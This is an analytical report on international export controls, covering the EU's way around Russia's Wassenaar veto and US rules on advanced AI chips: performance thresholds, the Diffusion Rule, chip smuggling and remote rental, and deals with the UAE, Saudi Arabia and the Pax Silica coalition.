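On 6 September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule that rewards countries for matching US controls by letting exporters send them listed items without an individual license. CSIS counted 24 technologies under the rule and eleven countries that had adopted or announced similar controls (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe). BIS decides eligibility separately for each technology, so a country that controls quantum computers but not chipmaking tools gets relief only for quantum computers. The rule resembles the benefits that Washington gave Switzerland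 and Finland in the 1980s for having working controls, even without a signed agreement.

National controls are also less effective when other countries don't adopt them, a problem that a common list is meant to prevent. Norway's government said that effective control was "dependent on as many countries as possible" introducing the same measures.

### How the European Union got round the veto

Gaps between national controls mattered most in the European Union, where goods move freely between 27 countries. An EU regulation sets a common list of dual-use items, normally drawn from the four supplier groups and the Chemical Weapons Convention. When Russia blocked additions in Wassenaar, the common list fell behind too. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted their own lists, which could differ in language and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates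 dual-use control list*. Goods could leave through the member with the loosest controls, the same weakness that the planned single market had threatened to create in CoCom. For this reason, Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called for a single set of controls.

The regulation already offered a partial remedy. Under Article 9, a member state reports its national list to the Commission, which publishes it. Article 10 then lets any other member state require a license for the items on that list. The Commission published a new compilation in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). But the gap remains wherever a government has not chosen to use another member state's list.

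The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) proposed a stronger solution, and the Council of the European Union, where the member governments sit, asked for an analysis of Article 17. That article lets the Commission amend the common list by itself, but only in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the supplier groups. The question was whether a commitment could count if the group had not adopted it.

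The Commission decided that it could, and proceeded as follows:

1. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items.
2. On 8 September the Commission adopted a regulation adding those items to the common list.
3. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and neither stopped it.
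4. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025.

The European Commission acknowledged in the memorandum accompanying its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) that Wassenaar had not yet added some of these items to its own list. This was the first time since the 2022 invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*.

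This reading stretches the words of Article 17. Governments do not normally accept a commitment as members of a group when the group has failed to agree on it. Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar, so it could not have accepted anything as a member. An exporter that needed a license for one of the new items could raise these points in court. The best defence is that the article refers to commitments accepted by member states and does not expressly require a consensus decision by the group.

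The Commission repeated the procedure in 2026. Its new list took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a software company. The extra entries, numbered in the 500s, now cover more equipment for making chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and machines that clean single wafers. The update also adds some advanced computing chips and the assemblies that contain them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The United Kingdom adopted entries similar to the EU's in December 2025. It planned to add controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing from 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

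At least 32 of Wassenaar's 42 members have now adopted some of the newer controls, counting its 26 EU members, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia and Norway. These measures do not bind the other ten, which include Russia, India, South Korea, Switzerland and Türkiye. Some of the ten may have similar controls, but "minus one" understates how many governments these measures leave out that a common list would have covered automatically.

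The approach also loses some influence over outsiders. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members of Wassenaar but adopt similar controls. If they copy only the official list, they miss the newer entries, and other governments must persuade them to add those separately.

The EU has not entirely escaped the consensus problem. The Commission relied on the agreement of all 27 member states, so one reluctant government might be able to hold up the next update. Bora and Rueda (2025) describe resistance from larger member states as a major obstacle to a common EU export control policy. The Commission's power to amend the list also comes up for renewal every five years, and the Commission asked for an extension in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

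### Four ways to limit a veto

Under majority voting, a single government could no longer block an update. But members would have to agree to majority voting by consensus. Russia would have no reason to agree in Wassenaar, and neither would China in the NSG. Other governments might object too, since France joined the NSG because it was promised consensus. Each member also applies the lists through its own law, so a government that lost a vote could ignore the result.

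A narrower change would set aside only the vote of the government whose conduct is in question. In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which included Russia, adopted such a rule for gross violations of its commitments, and it used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia that July. Its members agreed to the rule before most of them could know who would face it. Wassenaar's members could have done the same in 1996, when they were still negotiating the terms of Russia's participation, but they would now need Russia's consent.

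Suspension raises the same difficulty, because without a procedure for it every member, including Russia, would have to agree. CSIS found few precedents, one of them the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela in 2016. The Group of Eight had no procedure in 2014, so the other seven governments met without Russia. But all seven agreed, whereas Reinsch expects several Wassenaar members to oppose an expulsion, leaving the group "minus three or four". If expelled, Russia would also stop exchanging information on arms transfers with the other members and would no longer have even a political commitment to apply their lists.

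Observer status works better for applicants than for existing members that have turned hostile. An observer can attend and speak but cannot block a decision, and the EU already has this status in the NSG. Offering it to India would let members hear India's views without giving it a veto over Pakistan's admission. But India already has a right to consultation under the waiver, and it wants the standing of a full member. China could also block observer status for India, since that decision would need consensus too.

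The fourth remedy is a new, smaller group. Reinsch favours several "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the few countries that produce it. Such a group could exclude Russia from the start and reach decisions faster. CSIS reports several objections. Many governments have built their domestic law around the Wassenaar lists and do not want to replace them, and European officials worry that China would see a new group as aimed at it. A group of producers would also omit most of the countries through which goods pass. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight.

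Matching national controls, combined with the American license exception, already achieve some of what a smaller group would. Experts cited by CSIS think this is the most likely future for export controls, because governments can join one technology at a time and none can veto another's list. But BIS alone decides whose controls count as equivalent, and CSIS expects that Washington may resume applying its own rules abroad if its partners do not match them. A government that copies the American controls can trade more easily but has less formal say over them than Russia still has over Wassenaar's list.

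## How AI chip rules sort countries

The US government has written most of the rules on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export license and sorts other countries into those that can buy freely, those whose buyers must apply, and those that can expect a refusal. Other governments can comment or negotiate, but they have no vote. BIS has changed the categories several times since 2022, so a country's place can shift while its data centers are still under construction.

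### Which chips need a license

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a license to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a license only if it passed two thresholds, one for how fast it calculated and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then sold China a version of its H100 chip called the H800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

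BIS closed this gap a year later. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials dropped the connection threshold and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of calculations a chip can make per second at its peak, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H100 can make 989.5 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

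989.5 × 16 = 15,832

On 8-bit numbers the H100 makes twice as many calculations of half the length, and the result is the same.

A data-center chip needs a license if its TPP is 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of the H100's. BIS also requires a license for some chips below that limit, based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a license if its density is at least 5.92. Without this second measure, a buyer could get around the limit by wiring together many small, advanced chips.

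The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement from China to more than 40 other countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through them. BIS used its existing country lists. One of these, Country Group D:4, covers countries whose missile programmes concern the US government, and it brought Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates under chip licensing. Another, Country Group D:5, covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau needed a license wherever they took delivery.

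### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign-made goods as if they were American.

1. The chip meets the performance thresholds.
2. Its maker used certain American software or technology, or made it in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology.
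3. The destination or the buyer is one that the rule covers.

A chip that meets all three conditions needs an American license, even if a Taiwanese company ships it straight to a customer in the Gulf. Nearly every advanced chip meets the second condition, because the leading factories all use American tools and design software.

In the older supplier groups, each member enforces the common control list through its own law, and outsiders choose whether to adopt it. With chips, a country that hosts a data center comes under American rules when the hardware arrives, whether or not its parliament has agreed. The United States therefore needs the host's agreement less than CoCom's members needed Sweden's, but it still relies on local customs officers and police if someone tries to smuggle the chips out.

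### Relief for governments with matching controls

The United States has less power over chipmaking equipment because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that no American company can replace. BIS therefore offers other governments relief from its rules if they run comparable ones, under a policy of recognizing equivalent controls.

For its September 2024 license exception, BIS publishes a table listing the countries eligible for each item. An American company could therefore send a machine for making gate-all-around transistors to Japan without applying for a license, but would need an individual license to send the same machine to Malaysia.

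The exception does not cover finished AI chips, so a country that only wants to host chips cannot use it to get easier access, however strict its controls become.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a different approach three months later in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended American licensing to chipmaking machines that foreign companies build and sell to China and other embargoed destinations. A single chip made with American technology could bring a machine under the rule, and nearly all such machines contain at least one. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of the European Union.

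A Dutch toolmaker selling to China therefore needs permission only from the Dutch government, while a toolmaker in Singapore or South Korea may also need it from Washington. The American missile sanctions law similarly leaves exporters in MTCR countries to their own licensing offices. An exempt government mainly gains control over its own companies' sales, which matters more to countries that make chipmaking tools than to countries that only buy chips.

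Governments without the exemption could in principle earn it. Washington could also threaten to take it away, since BIS could remove a country whose controls fell behind.

### The Diffusion Rule's three tiers

On 15 January 2025, five days before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The rule would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers the country was in.

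- The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could import chips for use there without a limit.
- The middle tier was most of the world, including India, Brazil, the Gulf states, Singapore, Israel and Poland. Each country had a national cap on the chips it could import.
- The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, where BIS would refuse nearly all sales.

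The national cap was a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each.

Many chips would not have counted towards the cap, because an exception for small orders would have let a single customer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. This would have helped universities and hospitals, but also smugglers. Thirty front companies, each ordering 1,700 chips, could have imported 51,000 in a year, more than the country's whole three-year allowance.

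The Diffusion Rule gave its largest allowances to companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved in advance, and it offered two kinds of approval. The idea came from BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which had created a list of preapproved data centers three months earlier.

The "universal" kind was for companies based in top-tier countries. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire national cap.

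The "national" kind was open to companies based outside the bottom tier. It let a company accumulate up to about 320,000 H100s in a given country by the end of 2027 if it met security requirements. Hogan Lovells notes that BIS delayed some basic security obligations for approved companies until January 2026, while most of the rule's other requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025.

The Diffusion Rule's version of adherence was a separate offer to governments. A middle-tier country could double its cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement with Washington and bringing its export controls and technology security into line with American ones. If an H100 costs about $30,000, the additional 50,000 would have cost about $1.5 billion. In return for stricter controls, the government would have gained the right to buy the extra chips and the promise of closer relations.

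The company approvals weakened that offer, because a government that attracted one approved cloud company could have hosted more chips than the doubled cap allowed, without signing anything. The cap would have mattered most to countries that wanted domestic firms or public agencies to own the chips, and their governments were probably the least willing to accept American terms.

Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the rule in a BIS statement as "ensuring the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology across the world". A worldwide limit has one advantage over a list of suspect countries, which is that if smugglers move from Singapore to an unlisted country, a cap already applies there.

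The tiers offended some countries, though, including allies. Poland and 16 other EU members were in the middle tier while Germany and France were in the top one, even though goods move freely within the EU. Most of the 17 belong to Wassenaar and apply its lists, so they had already done what supplier groups usually ask. The Diffusion Rule also had no equivalent of those groups' published entry criteria, so countries could not see what they would have to do to move up.

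### Eighteen months without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American partners. Officials promised a replacement but did not say what it would contain.

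The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books even though officials had said they would not enforce it. The rule had moved the license requirement for Chinese companies operating abroad to a different section of the regulations from the one where BIS had placed it in 2023. As a result, according to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS received questions about whether the requirement still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered more than a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China needs a license wherever it is located, and had needed one since November 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the question concerned Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia. Until then, companies that wanted to sell to them could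 fairly say that the rules were unclear, and host governments had little chance of enforcing a rule that American lawyers were still debating.

Meanwhile the administration loosened its policy towards China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some sales to China and Macau. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, falls within both limits.

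An exporter has to meet several conditions, among them:

- total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them;
- an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country;
- the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and the application must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

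The first condition ties China's supply to American demand, so that supply has no fixed ceiling. A maker that had shipped 400,000 chips of one model to American customers could ship up to 200,000 to China. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as Brazil 50,000 chips over three years without special approvals.

The January rule applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. A Chinese company could therefore apply for H200s for a data center near Beijing with some hope of approval, but an application for an identical data center in Johor, Malaysia, would face a presumption of denial. Officials have a reason for the difference, since the rule's tests and limits depend on American ports and laboratories. But it is hard to explain to the Malaysian government, because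 it implies that the same chip is safer in China than in Malaysia.

The Commerce Department drafted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule but withdrew it in March 2026. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described plans for a scaled-back version, which officials might show to industry as early as September.

### Megaspeed and the Malaysian data centers

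Some Chinese companies were smuggling advanced chips into China, which was illegal, while others were renting them abroad, which was generally legal.

In the best-known smuggling case, American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, passed Nvidia chips to China, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $30,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 400,000 H100s, eight times what the Diffusion Rule's cap would have allowed all of Singapore.

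The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, then returned within two weeks. Newsweek reported in December that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or by Nvidia. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

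Megaspeed is one company, and the total leakage appears to be much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is equivalent to about a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. There are no official smuggling statistics to check the estimate against, but even if it is several times too high, the 2023 license requirements did not come close to stopping the trade.

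Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that giant data centers in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, had become a major source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. The companies rented this computing power, and the rentals involved no smuggling. Parekh argues that this was mostly a system the US government had chosen.

BIS had decided in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Malaysia was also not on the 2023 list of countries to which chip exports needed a license, so a Malaysian company could buy 10,000 H100s without a U.S. license and rent them all to a Chinese AI company. The chips stayed with the approved buyer in the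 approved country, so this was not diversion as export officials had always understood it.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS dealt with both problems in one rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal may have sped up the rule, but the August report shows officials were already planning to act on remote access.

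The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". An executive order changed the government's term, but the chips are the same.

To reduce smuggling, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The rule also brought back the license requirements for the countries BIS listed in 2023.

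The new requirement does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipments (monthly, according to Stan). An American cloud company could receive 20,000 chips at its own data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian company there would need one for its first shipment. The exclusion makes sense as a way to reduce smuggling, because American officials can inspect and prosecute American companies more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals in all five countries, and a government that wants its own firms to run AI data centers has reason to resent that.

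### The limit on renting

BIS controls rentals through a condition on the chips, without reversing its opinion that renting is not an export. An exporter needs a license for any destination country if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. Officials review these applications case by case. The rule also covers American-run data centers abroad, because the exclusion for American companies applies only to the five-country requirement.

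A total of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or around 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 each.

For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so that cluster totaled about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the new limit, and it was small by 2026 standards. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting a single site to train a leading model, but a smaller firm could still rent a few hundred chips.

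Morrison Foerster explains how BIS tried to prevent evasion of the limit. An operator with several sites must count them together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole. If chips are bought for a permitted use and their operator later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, the operator needs a license at that point, even if it was not a party to the original purchase. The rule still covers chips placed inside a foreign-made server.

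Some gaps remain. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so the linking test should catch it. Answering users' questions with a finished model does not require this, and a Chinese company could in principle spread that work over many unconnected data centers, each below the limit. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, although they run on the same chips. The license requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to reach chips that have never left the United States.

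Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Their operators had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments "contestable". A government deciding whether to align with American rules may notice that businesses that followed BIS's published advice now have to stop or seek a license.

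These are the routes by which a Chinese company could get H200s in December 2026:

| Route | American rule |
|---|---|
| Import them from the United States to China | License needed, reviewed case by case, with limits on quantity |
| Import them for its own data center in Malaysia | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP in a foreign data center | The chip supplier or data center operator needs a license, reviewed case by case |
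| Rent less than that | No license under the remote-access control |

### What governments can lose

Unlike earlier American chip rules, the November rule threatens host governments directly. BIS said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and listed possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. It could also put companies in those countries on the Entity List.

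In Verdier's terms, the Diffusion Rule offered countries a reward for joining, a doubled cap, while its successor penalizes them for staying out. Under Verdier's model, this kind of pressure brings in reluctant partners, who are harder to keep honest. Malaysia and Thailand could respond with a formal inspection system, and American officials would then have to find out whether it was working, in the same places where they failed to notice the earlier smuggling.

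The rule also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the three tiers, the national caps, and a control on the numerical weights of advanced AI models. BIS kept an exception for companies that need chips for manufacturing. It also kept the part that extended the foreign direct product rule to every destination, which would give the government the legal reach to impose new caps.

Chip designers in the five countries also face restrictions on having their chips made. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. The November rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome this presumption if they are in countries to which AI chip exports need a license. BIS wants to stop Chinese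 firms from ordering AI chips through a designer in a third country, but an honest start-up in Singapore or Brazil now has to prove more than a German start-up does before a factory will make its chips.

It is also unclear who in Washington decides these matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Foreign officials who have spent years persuading BIS that their country's controls are sound may now have to persuade other agencies too.

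### The same country on different lists

Because each rule had its own purpose, a country's place on one list is a poor guide to its place on the next.

| Country | Exempt from the 2024 equipment rule? | Diffusion Rule tier (never enforced) | License to import AI chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Top | No |
| Poland | Yes | Middle | No |
| South Korea | No | Top | No |
| India | No | Middle | No |
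| Brazil | No | Middle | Yes, except for American companies |
| Singapore | No | Middle | Yes, except for American companies |
| Malaysia | No | Middle | Yes, except for American companies |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Middle | Yes, since 2023 |
| China | No | Bottom | Yes, with case-by-case review for some chips |

The last column shows only whether the destination triggers a license requirement. Chinese companies need a license in every country in the table, and the limit on renting applies in all of them.

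Membership in the older supplier groups has little effect on how the AI chip rules treat a country. Brazil ended three missile projects to enter the MTCR and also belongs to the NSG, yet its companies now need a license for chips that Indian companies can import without one. Singapore cooperated with CoCom in the 1980s and still adopts controls similar to Wassenaar's. It is on the list because of the goods that pass through its companies, which its laws, though good on paper, had not stopped.

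A license requirement does not always mean fewer chips. The United Arab Emirates has needed licenses since 2023 but has negotiated access to very large numbers of chips. Malaysia, which needed none until November 2026, has no comparable agreement.

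## Deals and coalitions: the Gulf, India and Pax Silica

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would begin with a one-gigawatt data center and grow to five gigawatts, making it the largest such site outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, would lead a consortium with American companies.

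The two governments also agreed on a quota, which Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* puts at up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Reuters reported in 2025 that American companies would get the rest. The Diffusion Rule would have capped the whole country at about 49,900 H100s over three years, apart from chips for specially approved companies. By bargaining alone, the Emirates got much better terms than the published rule offered.

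### What has arrived in Abu Dhabi

Deliveries started slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. G42's allotment was 7 percent of the Emirates' quota for one year. American and Emirati officials first met as a working group in March 2026. The first chips under the agreement reached the Emirates in May, a year after the announcement.

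Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported in December that builders had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that engineers were only beginning to commission them.

Humain expects about 27,000 new Nvidia chips to need up to 84 megawatts, or about 3.1 kilowatts each, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate, the 200 megawatts in those buildings would run roughly 64,000 chips, an eighth of one year's Emirati quota. To use the whole quota, the Emirates would have to add about 1.6 gigawatts of data centers every year. After BIS stopped requiring licenses for the main buyers in July 2026, construction and electricity became the tighter limits.

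### The July 2026 upgrade

BIS set out the new terms in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). It removed the Emirates from its lists of countries with missile, chemical or biological programs of concern and put them in Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for the widest exceptions from licensing. BIS's table of favored countries has a column for each of the four supplier groups, and the Emirates are not marked in any of them. India reached A:5 in 2018, after joining three of the groups.

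The upgrade did not open the country to chips in general. BIS named the Emirates in the chip rules so that the license requirement would survive the move, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a law firm's briefing. Only these buyers can import AI chips without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies or contractors;
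- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Any other company can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications that involve MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The agency expects the upgrade to save only about 50 license applications and $950 of paperwork a year. The greater benefit to an approved company is that it can commit money to a data center knowing that officials will not refuse or delay the chips.

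Aleria, another large Abu Dhabi buyer, was not on the July list. It has deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Unless BIS had added it to the list by then, Aleria would have needed ordinary licenses.

### What Washington asked in return

Under the strictest condition, G42 and Core42 keep their approval after 6 April 2027 only if they become American companies or BIS renews it. The rule does not specify what becoming American would involve. CoCom and its successors relied on each government to control its own firms, whereas here Washington wants the firms themselves under American jurisdiction.

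The Emirates also promised to match their spending on AI infrastructure at home with equal spending in the United States. Aleria's expansion includes an American data center. Separately, the Emirates reaffirmed a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It is safer to treat that pledge as an ambition, because $140 billion a year is roughly a quarter of the Emirates' annual economic output.

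BIS relies on the UAE's export controls, which it considers effective, and keeps an export control officer in the country. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was already phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its American partnerships.

G42 can still rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it needs a license before it can use newly delivered chips to rent them more than 12 million TPP. Approval does not override BIS's rules on how buyers use the chips, and BIS added its limit on renting to those rules in November 2026.

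BIS's announcement of the upgrade, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), lists the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, ahead of its efforts to prevent diversion. Yet *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, names the Emirates among the places through which smugglers had taken chips to China. Four months after the upgrade, BIS cited diversion when it required licenses in Singapore and Malaysia, whose governments could copy the Emirates' customs controls but not its role in the war.

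They also have no general rule to look to. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on other rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS upgrades UAE export control status* (2026).

### Saudi Arabia's chips

Saudi Arabia has chips on order but no comparable change in its status. Its sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025, and Nvidia announced it would supply 18,000 GB300 chips in a first phase and several hundred thousand over five years. According to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), by September 2026 Humain had partnerships with companies including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and xAI, and was preparing to go public. Its planned data centers could reach several gigawatts.

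The capacity in operation is smaller. By the end of August 2026, Humain was serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" with AMD's MI355X chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced the 27,000 additional Nvidia chips, the first of which are due to be deployed before the end of the year and others in 2027.

An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's plan, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The remaining 34 megawatts can power about 11,000 chips for everyone else. As in Abu Dhabi, the host supplies land, money and electricity, and an American company uses most of the computing power.

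The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to Humain's November 2025 authorization. But Saudi Arabia is still on the list of countries whose missile programmes concern Washington and has no list of approved buyers, so each large purchase needs a license.

### What the members of Pax Silica signed

The United States negotiated with the Gulf governments one at a time. In December 2025 the State Department also launched a coalition, Pax Silica, to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration on 12 December with representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and the Emirates attended without signing. The Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026, Helberg said in Washington later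 that month (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026).

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and contains few commitments that anyone could check. Its signers "recognize" that reliable supply chains matter, "encourage" partnerships and "believe" in private enterprise. The words "export control" do not appear. In the closest passage, the signers "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology. The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own policies, and the signers have no common control list or licensing standard.

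The signers are equally cautious about supply. They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, but they don't define a trusted partner or set any quantity. The Elcano Royal Institute calls the document a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy.

The coalition grew quickly. At a summit in June 2026 it added the European Union, three EU member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's article for the think tank ORF America, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as members. Press reports name 23 countries and the European Union, matching the 24 signatories counted in Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains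 Amid China Competition*. Taiwan had taken part earlier in the year without signing, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026).

At the same summit, 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Signing it did not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Helberg said the idea behind the statement was that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

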